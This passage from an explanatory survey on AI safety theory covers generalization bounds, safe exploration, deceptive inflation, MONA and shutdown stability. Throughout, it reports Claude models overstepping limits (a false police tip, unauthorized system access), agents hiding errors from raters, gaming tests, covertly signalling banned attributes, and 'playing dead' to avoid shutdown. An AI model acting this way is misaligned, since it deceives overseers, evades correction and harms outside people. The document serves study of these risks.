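Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a bound on how well such a student does. Measure the distance between two functions by their average squared difference. The misfit is the distance between the student's answers and the teacher's. Then

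student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The proof assumes that the student finds the function in its class that is closest to the teacher's answers. The class must contain the truth (realizability) and all averages of its members (convexity). The student is then the projection of the teacher onto a convex set, so the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The bound follows as in Pythagoras's theorem.

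Suppose two essays both deserve a score of 3, and the teacher gives them 2.8 and 3.6. The student can only give both essays the same score, so it gives them 3.2. The student's error is 0.04, which is the teacher's error of 0.20 minus the misfit of 0.16. The student improves because it can't copy the teacher's inconsistency. If the teacher had given both essays 3.6, the student would have copied the mistake, with no misfit and no guaranteed gain. If the essays really deserved 2.8 and 3.6, the true scores would lie outside the student's class, and the misfit of 0.16 would all be student error.

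The functions a student can learn form a convex class if it retrains only a final linear layer on fixed features, or if it is a network in the kernel limit. Full fine-tuning of a language model generally doesn't give a convex class. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of their result for a student that can only get within ε of the truth and sees n of the teacher's answers. This version adds error terms proportional to √ε and n^(−1/4), so halving the second term takes 16 times as many answers.

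In the simulations, the gain matched the misfit almost exactly, including in three tests where the class wasn't convex. The match was looser on real data. When the student predicted the lipophilicity of molecules, its error exceeded the simple bound by 0.04 to 0.17 for all eight teachers. On another set of molecules, the bound was sometimes negative. Squared error can't be negative, so the extra error terms must have been substantial. The bound was still useful for choosing a teacher, because on both of these datasets the teacher with the lowest bound produced the best student.

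GPT-4's tasks involved choosing between categories, which the original theorem doesn't cover. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to classification. They acknowledge that the student's class is often not convex in practice, and offer a version for weighted averages of k strong models, with an error term that vanishes as k grows. Burns and colleagues found that students gained more when they disagreed more with their teachers, and that discouraging a student from copying its teacher helped. This fits the theorem's main idea, but the student was a single fine-tuned model, not an average of many.

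Disagreement can also be a bad sign. In one simulation, Charikar and colleagues gave both models so little pretraining data that the larger one learned worse features than the smaller one. The student then lost an amount of accuracy roughly equal to the misfit. Developers can measure how much a student disagrees with its human supervisors, but on questions the supervisors can't answer, developers have no direct way to check whether the student's class contains the true function.

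## Environments that are fully observed, memoryless and reset

Many proofs about reinforcement learning assume that the agent sees the current state, that this state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next, and that the environment resets after each episode, which undoes any mistakes.

### What each assumption does in a proof

In a fully observed environment, the agent always knows which state it is in, so a proof can define a policy as a map from states to actions. Suppose a robot looks after a pot plant and earns one point for each day the plant is alive. If the robot can measure the soil's moisture, "water when dry" may be the best possible rule. If it sees only the pot, it can't tell wet soil from dry, and a rule based on what it sees must prescribe the same action for both.

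The Markov assumption allows a proof to pool data from different visits to the same state. If the probabilities are the same on every dry day, then 100 dry days are 100 samples from one distribution, and their average estimates the effect of watering. But the average mixes different situations if the probabilities also depend on unrecorded history, such as two weeks of heavy watering that rotted the roots. The same problem arises when people adapt to an agent's earlier behaviour, because the state does not record that history.

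Treating the whole history as the state always restores the Markov property, but then no state ever occurs twice, so there are no repeated visits to average over. A language-model agent that works from its full transcript has this problem, so it has to generalize between similar transcripts.

### Why regret guarantees need recoverable mistakes

Resets limit how much reward a mistake can lose. Suppose there are none, and the robot's plant is either a cactus, which dies if the robot waters it on the first day, or a fern, which dies if the robot doesn't. A dead plant earns nothing more. Whatever probability the robot gives to watering, it kills at least one of the two species at least half the time. For that species, its expected regret is at least about 500 points over 1,000 days and 500,000 over a million. No learning algorithm can guarantee lower regret for both species, because the robot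 can only find out which plant it has by doing something that may kill it.

If someone instead replaces a dead plant with another of the same species at the start of each month, the robot loses at most 31 points from the mistake and won't repeat it. For tasks without episodes, proofs limit the loss from a mistake by assuming that the agent can reach any state from any other. If getting back takes at most 50 steps, the agent loses about 50 steps of reward.

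Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, contrast the assumption that every mistake is recoverable with the common assumption that noise is normally distributed. Algorithms that assume normal noise often do only slightly worse on real noise, but those that assume every mistake is recoverable can fail catastrophically, because that assumption rules out catastrophes.

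### Exploring until something breaks

Asymptotic optimality is less demanding than low regret. It requires only that an agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. A robot whose plant has died meets this standard, since nothing it could do would earn more reward.

Cohen and colleagues show that even this goal is dangerous. They consider agents that are guaranteed to become optimal in every environment a program can simulate. With probability 1, any given event either happens to such an agent or becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent eventually stops getting recognizable opportunities to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom of action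 before it could no longer destroy itself.

The proof shows that such an agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose a robot has thrown itself down the stairs five times and gained nothing. Its experience still fits a world where the sixth fall brings the maximum reward forever. A program can simulate that world, so the guarantee covers it, and the robot has to try again. The same argument applies after every later fall. If each fall has a 1 percent chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 1,000 falls is about 0.004 percent.

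The theorem assumes the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. A slightly weaker version covers agents that become optimal only on average over time. These include an agent based on Thompson sampling, the method Wyeth and colleagues used for unknown games.

AIXI avoids this outcome because it isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a one-half chance that it always gives 0. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it again at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that the action will never give a reward is about 99 percent. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so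 the agent stops trying it, even though it may be missing higher rewards.

Nobody has given a language-model agent this guarantee, so the theorem doesn't predict that such agents will destroy themselves. It does give developers a reason not to want the guarantee when some mistakes are permanent.

### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to defer. When it doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. In the limit, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it defers falls to zero.

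The proof assumes unlimited computation and the realizability of both the environment and the mentor's policy. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task but must be safe, so an agent learning to fly needs a pilot as its mentor. Letting the mentor act can be safer than letting it veto the agent's plans. A person may never take some dangerous series of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognize the danger for the same reason when an agent proposes it.

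Mentee can still take a disastrous action because of mistaken beliefs. Cohen and Hutter addressed this in another 2020 paper with a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan using whichever of its more plausible world models predicts the worst outcome. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it has a high probability of never causing a kind of event that has not happened before.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) limits how often the agent may ask for help. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs. This is much harder than keeping the average error low. An algorithm whose average error shrinks like 1/√T has an average error of 0.01 per round over 10,000 rounds, which would normally count as good. If that error is the chance of catastrophe in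 each round, the chance of surviving all the rounds is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor questions forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. For example, if the robot gets a new plant species each week and can't infer how to treat it from earlier species, it has to ask about each one. If it guesses, its chance of keeping 20 plants alive is about one in a million. But if the mentor follows a rule that the agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, there is an algorithm for which both regret and the rate of questions approach zero. Regret is measured against the mentor, so the guarantee means little if the mentor is careless.

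*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to agents that also have to earn reward in an MDP with traps. The agent mostly follows a standard algorithm and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Over T steps, its regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than T. The proof relies on local generalization, the assumption that advice about one state is also useful in similar states. A neural network's estimate of similarity may be poor, as in Leike and colleagues' test with the shifted lava lake.

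### Tests that reached real websites

Developers often test agents on machines they can wipe and restore, so a harmful action should ruin at most one run. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models affected things that a restart doesn't restore. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

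In one July test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and Claude used its form to send the police a false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The police website marked the tip as spam.

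According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The theorems about mentors require an agent that stops in that situation.

Two other groups of incidents were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. This is also a failure of full observation, because no policy can treat a real target differently from a simulated one that looks exactly the same.

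In the other group, AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. The runs used a hacking challenge with cyber safeguards switched off, so 9 in 43 isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. Runs that reach the same real systems may not be independent, because one run can change what the next one finds.

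Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This makes resets work again but makes the tests less like real use, where many agents have internet access.

### Raters who see only the log

It can be hard to find out afterwards what an agent did. When Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cybersecurity incidents, it missed one of the four. People who rate an agent's work for training usually see much less than a full transcript.

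Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model raters who see only part of what happened. From what they see, the raters form a belief about the rest, and they tend to prefer whichever run has the higher expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, standard training then favours the policy whose runs look best on average. How good a policy looks, J_obs, is related to how good it is, J, by

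J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which raters overestimate its runs and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher E⁺ and looks better. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower E⁻ and is really worse, for example because it spends too much effort proving that it did the work.

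Suppose one policy looks best to raters but another is best. The one that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification, or both. Lang and colleagues prove this for raters who always observe the same thing when the same events occur.

In the simplest example, an assistant installs some software and the rater sees only the log. Suppose success is worth 3, a failure with an error message is worth −1, and a failure with the message hidden is worth −2, because the user doesn't find out. Skipping the installation is worth 0, and half of attempts succeed. An honest attempt is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average, and one that hides any error is worth (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5.

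When the installation is missing from the log, the rater thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80 percent chance that it skipped the job. The rater therefore values a silent log at −0.4, which is better than a visible error. Hiding errors then appears to be worth (3 − 0.4)/2 = 1.3, so training favours it over honesty. This is deceptive inflation, with an E⁺ of 0.8. It stops only if the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 50 percent.

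In a second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the assistant adds a long report. The user dislikes the report, which lowers the value of success from 3 to 2. Suppose a rater who sees a silent log assigns probability q to a successful installation and 1 − q to the assistant having skipped it. To the rater, skipping looks worth 3q. A quiet attempt looks worth (3q − 1)/2, which is always less because the attempt sometimes produces an error. An attempt with a report looks worth (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Training therefore favours long reports (overjustification) if q is below one sixth and skipping the work if q is higher. It never favours the quiet attempt, although that is the best option.

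Developers could try to correct for what raters believe. When Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm the rater's true beliefs, it found the best policy in three of four simulated settings, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Standard training found it in none. A small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the result if comparisons would determine each run's value given the correct beliefs. That condition fails in the first example, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so comparisons can't show how the rater values each case. Raters also differ, and no one knows what each of them believes about the unseen work of a coding agent.

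Lang and colleagues cite related evidence from language models. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people with limited time that the models' answers were right, but not better at answering correctly. This resembles deceptive inflation, though these people mainly lacked time to check the answers.

### Training on short horizons

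A long task gives an agent more chances to influence how people will judge it. Developers could reduce the incentive to do so by rewarding each step separately. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method of this kind. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an action according to

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the action itself and the other terms are later rewards. MONA uses

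r₁ + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

One experiment testing MONA uses a grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent gains 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, because the designers want only one box delivered. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can deliver two, which raises its score as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. With a long horizon, the agent learned to do this. With MONA, blocking the camera loses 0.01 points and earns no approval, and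 the agent delivered one box.

The other experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy, so its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on better tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its programs were better. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which makes the setting less realistic.

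In the last experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, calling the same finances healthy for a Welsh applicant and worrying for an English one. With MONA, nationality had no effect on its decisions. A penalty for mentioning nationality probably didn't cause the hidden signals, since they also appeared when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty.

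The incentive returned when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the result served as approval. The model learned to signal nationality to the copy. Overseers therefore have to judge whether a step looks sensible without seeing what it leads to, and so give up useful information.

MONA has other drawbacks. An agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognize as good, such as AlphaGo's Go move that experts first took for a blunder. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing code that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring for them.

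Tools let a model do more in a single step. A model can write one command that starts a program running for a week, and an overseer may find that command as hard to judge as a week of separate actions. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps small enough for overseers to judge accurately.

Memory matters because an agent's influence can outlast an episode. Suppose a coding agent leaves a note that makes its next session's tests easier to pass. If training rewards each session separately, the agent gets no reward for leaving the note. If developers later train on the combined result of several sessions, the agent is rewarded for such notes. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that population-based training can also reward them. Even without such changes, MONA only removes one reason training might produce long-term schemes. It doesn't remove long-term goals that a model has acquired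 in some other way, such as from pretraining.

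## Calculating how an error in an assumption changes the conclusion

An approximate version of a theorem replaces "if the assumption holds exactly" with "if the assumption holds to within ε, the conclusion holds to within f(ε)". The cleaning robot's reward function was a simple case, since an error of ε in every state reduced the reward it earned by at most 20ε. Errors in an agent's model of its environment can cause a larger loss, because each one also affects the steps that follow.

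### A small error at every step

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002, compares the value of one policy in two MDPs, such as the real environment and a simulator. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the simulator gives them correctly, and that in every state its next-state probabilities are within τ of the real ones in total variation distance.

Let D be the largest gap between a state's real value and its value in the simulator. A state's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The simulator can lead to the wrong next states, which shifts the value by at most γτ/(1 − γ), because no state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ). It can also give those next states the wrong values, which adds at most γD. So

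D ≤ γτ/(1 − γ) + γD

and therefore

D ≤ γτ/(1 − γ)²

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead still matter. The table shows the bound for an error of 0.1 percent per step, next to the tightest possible bound.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon and highest possible value | Simulation lemma | Tightest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |

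A horizon ten times as long makes the lemma's bound about a hundred times as large. At a discount factor of 0.999, the bound is so loose that it rules out almost nothing.

The last column comes from Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The usual proof counts a new error at every step, even for runs in which the simulator has already gone wrong. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two distributions of states, which is at least (1 − τ)ᵗ after t steps. This gives

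D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − τ))

No smaller bound is possible. If a robot really earns one point per step forever, but its simulator includes a 0.1 percent chance per step of a permanent breakdown, the gap equals the bound. A policy that is optimal in the simulator can lose up to twice the bound in reality, which is 18 points out of 100 at a discount factor of 0.99 and nearly all the available points at 0.999.

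For tasks that give a single score between 0 and 1 at the end, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses the same idea to prove that the two distributions differ after H steps by at most Hτ or 1, whichever is smaller. With τ at 0.1 percent, the expected score can be off by 0.1 after 100 steps and by 1, the full range, after 1,000. Tracking how much the two distributions overlap lowers the 1,000-step figure to 0.63. A safety result from a simulator is therefore much weaker evidence about an agent that works for days than about one that answers a single question, unless the simulator's errors tend to cancel out or fade.

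### Features that are nearly good enough

An agent with a huge number of possible actions can't learn the value of each one separately. It can instead describe each action by d features and predict its value as a weighted sum of them. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove that the agent sometimes can't learn quickly even if some choice of weights predicts every value to within ε.

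Suppose a robot makes 20 left-or-right choices, which lead to one of about a million rooms. One room has a reward of 1 and the rest have nothing. Developers describe each room by a list of about 11,000 numbers, chosen so that any two lists are nearly perpendicular as vectors. If a linear model uses the rewarded room's list as its weights, it predicts 1 for that room and at most 0.1 in size for every other. So whichever room has the reward, some set of weights predicts the reward in every room to within 0.1. But the lists don't help the robot find the reward, because finding one room empty rules out only that room. Even with a perfect map, the robot has to try about half a million rooms on average.

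In general, the number of attempts can grow exponentially with the number of steps H once the representation error reaches about √(H/d), where d is the number of features. Du and colleagues note that almost any random features make this problem hard. The theorem shows that a small representation error alone doesn't guarantee fast learning. It doesn't show that trained agents will fail, because a trained network's features aren't random and few tasks hide all their reward in one place.

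Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, show what an agent can still achieve. It tries a few well-chosen actions, fits the weights to the results, and picks the action with the highest prediction. Its loss is then at most about

2ε(1 + √(2d))

With 1,000 features, an error of ε in the assumption leads to a loss of at most about 91ε, and the agent needs fewer than 8,000 tries however many actions there are. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.001 is manageable because the agent loses at most about 0.09. An ε of 0.1 raises the bound to about 9, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1. Limiting the loss to 2ε instead requires more than 10 trillion tries for some sets of 1,000 features.

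When actions have consequences over many steps, the horizon multiplies this amplification. Lattimore and colleagues prove a loss of order ε√d/(1 − γ)². With d = 1,000 features, ε = 0.001 and a discount factor γ = 0.99, that is about 316, ignoring constant factors, which is more than the maximum value of any policy, 100.

Extra structure can reduce the amplification. In *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, Maran and Szepesvári (2026) study kernel methods, where the general bound multiplies ε by the square root of an effective number of features. For some kernels, such as a periodic kernel that gives less weight to faster oscillations, they replace the square root with a factor that grows only logarithmically. They warn that standard kernels on a bounded domain don't automatically meet the condition for this smaller factor, so developers would have to check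 it for the kernel they use.

### How to tell whether a bound is vacuous

A bound is vacuous if it allows every possible outcome. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the example of a bound that puts the error rate above 100 percent. One can check a bound by calculating it with numbers from a real system and comparing the result with what a trivial method, such as guessing, would achieve.

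The Hoeffding bound on test scores covers a model that developers chose before they saw the tests. Training chooses a model using the data, so a guarantee based on the training data has to cover every model that training could have chosen. If there are N possible models and m independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the true error rate and the error rate in training is at most

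√((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

A network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has 112 billion bits, so N is 2 to the power of 112 billion and ln N is about 78 billion. With a million examples, the upper bound on the gap is about 197. Error rates can't exceed 1, so this bound gives no information. It drops below 1 at about 39 billion examples and reaches 0.1 at about 4 trillion.

Olmo 3's developers trained a network of this size on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which would be enough if each token were an independent example. But the tokens in a document depend on each other, and there are far fewer documents than tokens.

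### Bounds that rule something out for language models

The formula gives all N models equal weight. A compression bound instead assigns higher prior probability to models with shorter descriptions, and replaces ln N with roughly the compressed size in bits times ln 2. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) used this approach to obtain the first non-vacuous generalization bounds for language models. The method treats whole documents as the independent examples, and requires such severe compression that the compressed models produce ungrammatical text.

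*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead. It evaluates publicly available versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models, already compressed to 2 bits per parameter, on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the compressed size adds only about 6 percentage points to the measured error. The resulting bound is that the model's top guess for the next token is wrong at most 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for random guessing. The bound for the 70-billion-parameter model is worse, at 58.3 percent, because its compressed size is larger and the dataset is the same.

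These figures apply to the compressed model. They bound its expected error, averaged over the contexts in the dataset, if someone redrew each context's next token from the distribution that produced the text. They don't cover new contexts or what the model writes when it continues its own text.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightens the bound on the gap between expected and training loss by using how much the loss varies from token to token. For a typical model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats per token, and random guessing would give a loss of about 11. In the Pythia family of open models, the bound improved as model size and training data grew in proportion. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't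 limit the error on whole sequences or the quality of generated text.

A non-vacuous bound can still guarantee very little. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), the bound for the small model GPT-2 is 20.1 bits per token with 32,000 calibration samples and 14.8 with 200,000. Random guessing gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so only the second bound is non-vacuous, and a model could satisfy it while being barely better than chance.

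*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) has the result closest to how developers train agents. It compresses only the change that reinforcement learning makes to a fixed base model, so the base model's billions of parameters don't count toward the compressed size. If the change takes 100 bits and training uses 10,000 prompts, the model scores at most about 6 percentage points lower on new prompts than on the training prompts, with 95 percent confidence. For a change of 10 million 16-bit numbers, the same formula gives a limit of about 7,400 percentage points, which is vacuous because scores can't differ by more than 100.

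Zhu and colleagues made such small changes work by first training a teacher with ordinary reinforcement learning, then training a student with very few trainable parameters to imitate it. The student kept 84 to 97 percent of the performance of standard fine-tuning. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percent of the measured accuracy in maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

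The theorem assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. It covers multi-step tasks only if the environment responds in a fixed way or with randomness that doesn't change over time, so it excludes live online tools. The bound applies to the reward the checker gives, so if an agent has learned to exploit a bug in the checker, the bound guarantees that the exploit will keep working.

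Developers who only want to know how accurate a finished model is don't need compression bounds, because they can apply Hoeffding's inequality to its results on fresh test data. Compression bounds are more useful for explaining why trained models generalize.

### Corrections for finite width

Theorems about infinitely wide networks also have approximate versions. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) writes a network's behaviour as a series in 1/n, where n is the width. The first term is the infinite-width result and the next is the main correction.

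The small network from the section on infinite width shows how this works. Its output is a sum of n products of two weights, divided by √n, and its neural tangent kernel for the input 1 starts near 2. Suppose training on this input raises the output from 0 to f in very small steps. The kernel then ends at

2√(1 + f²/n) ≈ 2 + f²/n

For f = 1 and n = 100, the correction is 0.01, and the first-order formula is almost exact. For f = 100 at the same width, the kernel rises to about 20, but the formula gives 102. A correction in 1/n is therefore reliable only when it is small, and whether a width of 100 is enough depends on how far training has to move the network.

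A developer can't establish that the infinite-width theory applies to a network from its width alone, because depth also matters and training choices can too. According to *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), the kernel's random variation at the start of training grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) calculates corrections to a trained network's predictions from its depth and the widths of its layers. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, 2020) reports experiments in which large learning rates and weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, broke the match between finite and infinite networks.

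### Does an agent that accepts shutdown still accept it in a similar environment?

A worst-case guarantee covers every environment in a stated set. Suppose a policy is worth 90 in a simulator with a discount factor of 0.99. Lobel and Parr's bound guarantees that it is worth at least 81 in every environment whose transition probabilities are within 0.1 percent of the simulator's. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) proves guarantees of this kind for shutdown, which it models as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave.

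Their first theorem concerns near-optimal agents with a known reward function. Suppose every policy within ε of optimal reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average. Then in every sufficiently similar environment that meets one further condition, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches shutdown in at most N + 1 steps. They measure similarity with a bisimulation metric, under which two states are close if each action earns similar rewards in both and leads to states that are also close.

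The further condition is that no other state closely resembles shutdown. Suppose someone rewires the robot's off button so that it puts the robot on standby, where it has a one-in-a-million chance of waking up at each step. This change is tiny under the bisimulation metric, because a robot on standby does almost nothing for a very long time. But the robot never reaches the off state. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead" and prove that, without the condition, arbitrarily small changes can cause it.

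The theorem shows that some tolerance exists, but it may be too small to be useful. Computing the distance between two environments with 1,000 states each could take more than 10¹⁵ operations. The definition of safety is also weak. An agent can count as safe even if it resists shutdown for a while before accepting it, or if it has only a small chance of switching off at every step.

A second theorem covers a fixed policy, such as a language model, and doesn't assume that it is optimal. The states include the model's internal representations of its inputs, and the policy must change smoothly as these representations move. For small enough changes to the environment, the probability of eventually reaching shutdown falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

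h(1 + h) × the number of safe states

Here h = 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the agent can still reach shutdown. h is roughly how long the agent can stay in those states. With one safe state, the multiplier is 10,100 when λ = 0.99 and about a million when λ = 0.999. As in the simulation lemma, the bound grows with the square of a time horizon.

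The bound is hard to use because the size of the change is a sum over all states. Suppose there are a million states and each representation moves by 0.001. Even if the model's action probabilities change no faster than its representations, the size is 500 million, so the bound allows a probability to fall by up to about 5 trillion, when no probability can fall by more than 1. Gunter and colleagues add that more capable models will represent tests and real use more differently, because they are better at telling the two apart. Developers can at least measure this difference in a model they have access to.

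### Close on average and close everywhere

The simulation lemma assumes the simulator is nearly right in every state. As with reward functions, a small average error isn't enough, because a new policy may spend most of its time in the few states where the simulator is badly wrong.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version of the lemma that uses the average error on the data the agent collected. This version adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Developers can estimate the average error more easily, but the guarantee weakens as training changes the policy.

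The same choice explains why small representation errors are harmless in some settings. Lattimore and colleagues point out that the factor of √d disappears if examples come from a fixed distribution and only the average error matters. An agent looking for the best action, however, needs accurate predictions for particular actions, including rare ones.

A model can be "close everywhere" in its individual probabilities without being close in total variation distance. If it gives each of a million possible next states a probability within one in a million of the truth, the errors can still add up to a total variation distance of one half. Du and colleagues prove that learning can take exponentially many attempts when a linear model is close only in its individual probabilities, and cite algorithms that learn efficiently when it is close in total variation.

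A worst-case distance is sometimes stricter than necessary. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (Liu, Yin and Wang, 2023) allows larger errors for worse actions. Under this condition, a standard algorithm's regret over T rounds grows only about as fast as √T, whereas it can grow in proportion to T when the same error is allowed for every action. The condition suits problems where the agent only has to recognize good actions, but it is hard to check in advance because nobody yet knows how bad each action is.

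### A template for quantified claims

A claim that a theorem applies approximately to a trained system should have this form:

*If the system is within [tolerance] of the idealization, measured by [distance], then the conclusion holds with a loss of at most [loss]. Developers can or cannot measure the distance, by [method].*

If a simulator's next-state probabilities differ from the real ones by a total variation distance of at most 0.001 for every state and action, then a policy that is optimal in the simulator loses at most 18 points out of 100 in the real environment, at a discount factor of 0.99. Developers can estimate this distance in states they can sample many times, but not in states they have never reached.

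| Result | Distance | Tolerance | Loss | Can developers measure the distance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and colleagues, 1,000 features | Largest prediction error over all actions | 0.001 | 0.09 | Not without knowing every action's value |
| Zhu and colleagues, 100-bit change and 10,000 prompts | Difference between training and future prompts | None | 6 percentage points | Only partly, since future prompts are unknown |
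| Gunter and colleagues, near-optimal policies | Bisimulation distance between environments | Positive, but of unknown size | One extra step before shutdown | Only in small environments |

Developers can sometimes combine two results to cover a case that one of them excludes. The bound from Zhu and colleagues assumes no shift in the prompts, but developers can account for a shift by adding the total variation distance to the loss, as they can for test failure rates. A shift of 0.1 then raises the possible loss from 6 to 16 percentage points. If developers can't measure the distance, they may be able to limit it, for instance by letting the agent accept only the kinds of task they tested.

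## Checking a theorem against a trained system

Often nobody can fill in this template, either because no one has proved an approximate version of the theorem or because developers can't measure the distance. Developers can still list every assumption in the argument and their evidence for each.

### Writing out the assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI agent that does research for an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours and sends out a research paper, and then the company resets the machines. The company trains the agent with prover-estimator debate and keeps training it during use. The table shows the sketch's support for each step of the argument.

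| Main claim | What it requires | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The debaters are near equilibrium | Debaters with realistic computing power could get there | Proof |
| | Training has settled down | Observation that further training brings little gain |
| | Training can find the equilibrium in a reasonable time | Weak, from a proof about tabular games |
| | Exploration hacking is the main thing that could prevent this | None ("mostly a hunch") |
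| | The models aren't exploration hacking | None, for lack of a reliable method |
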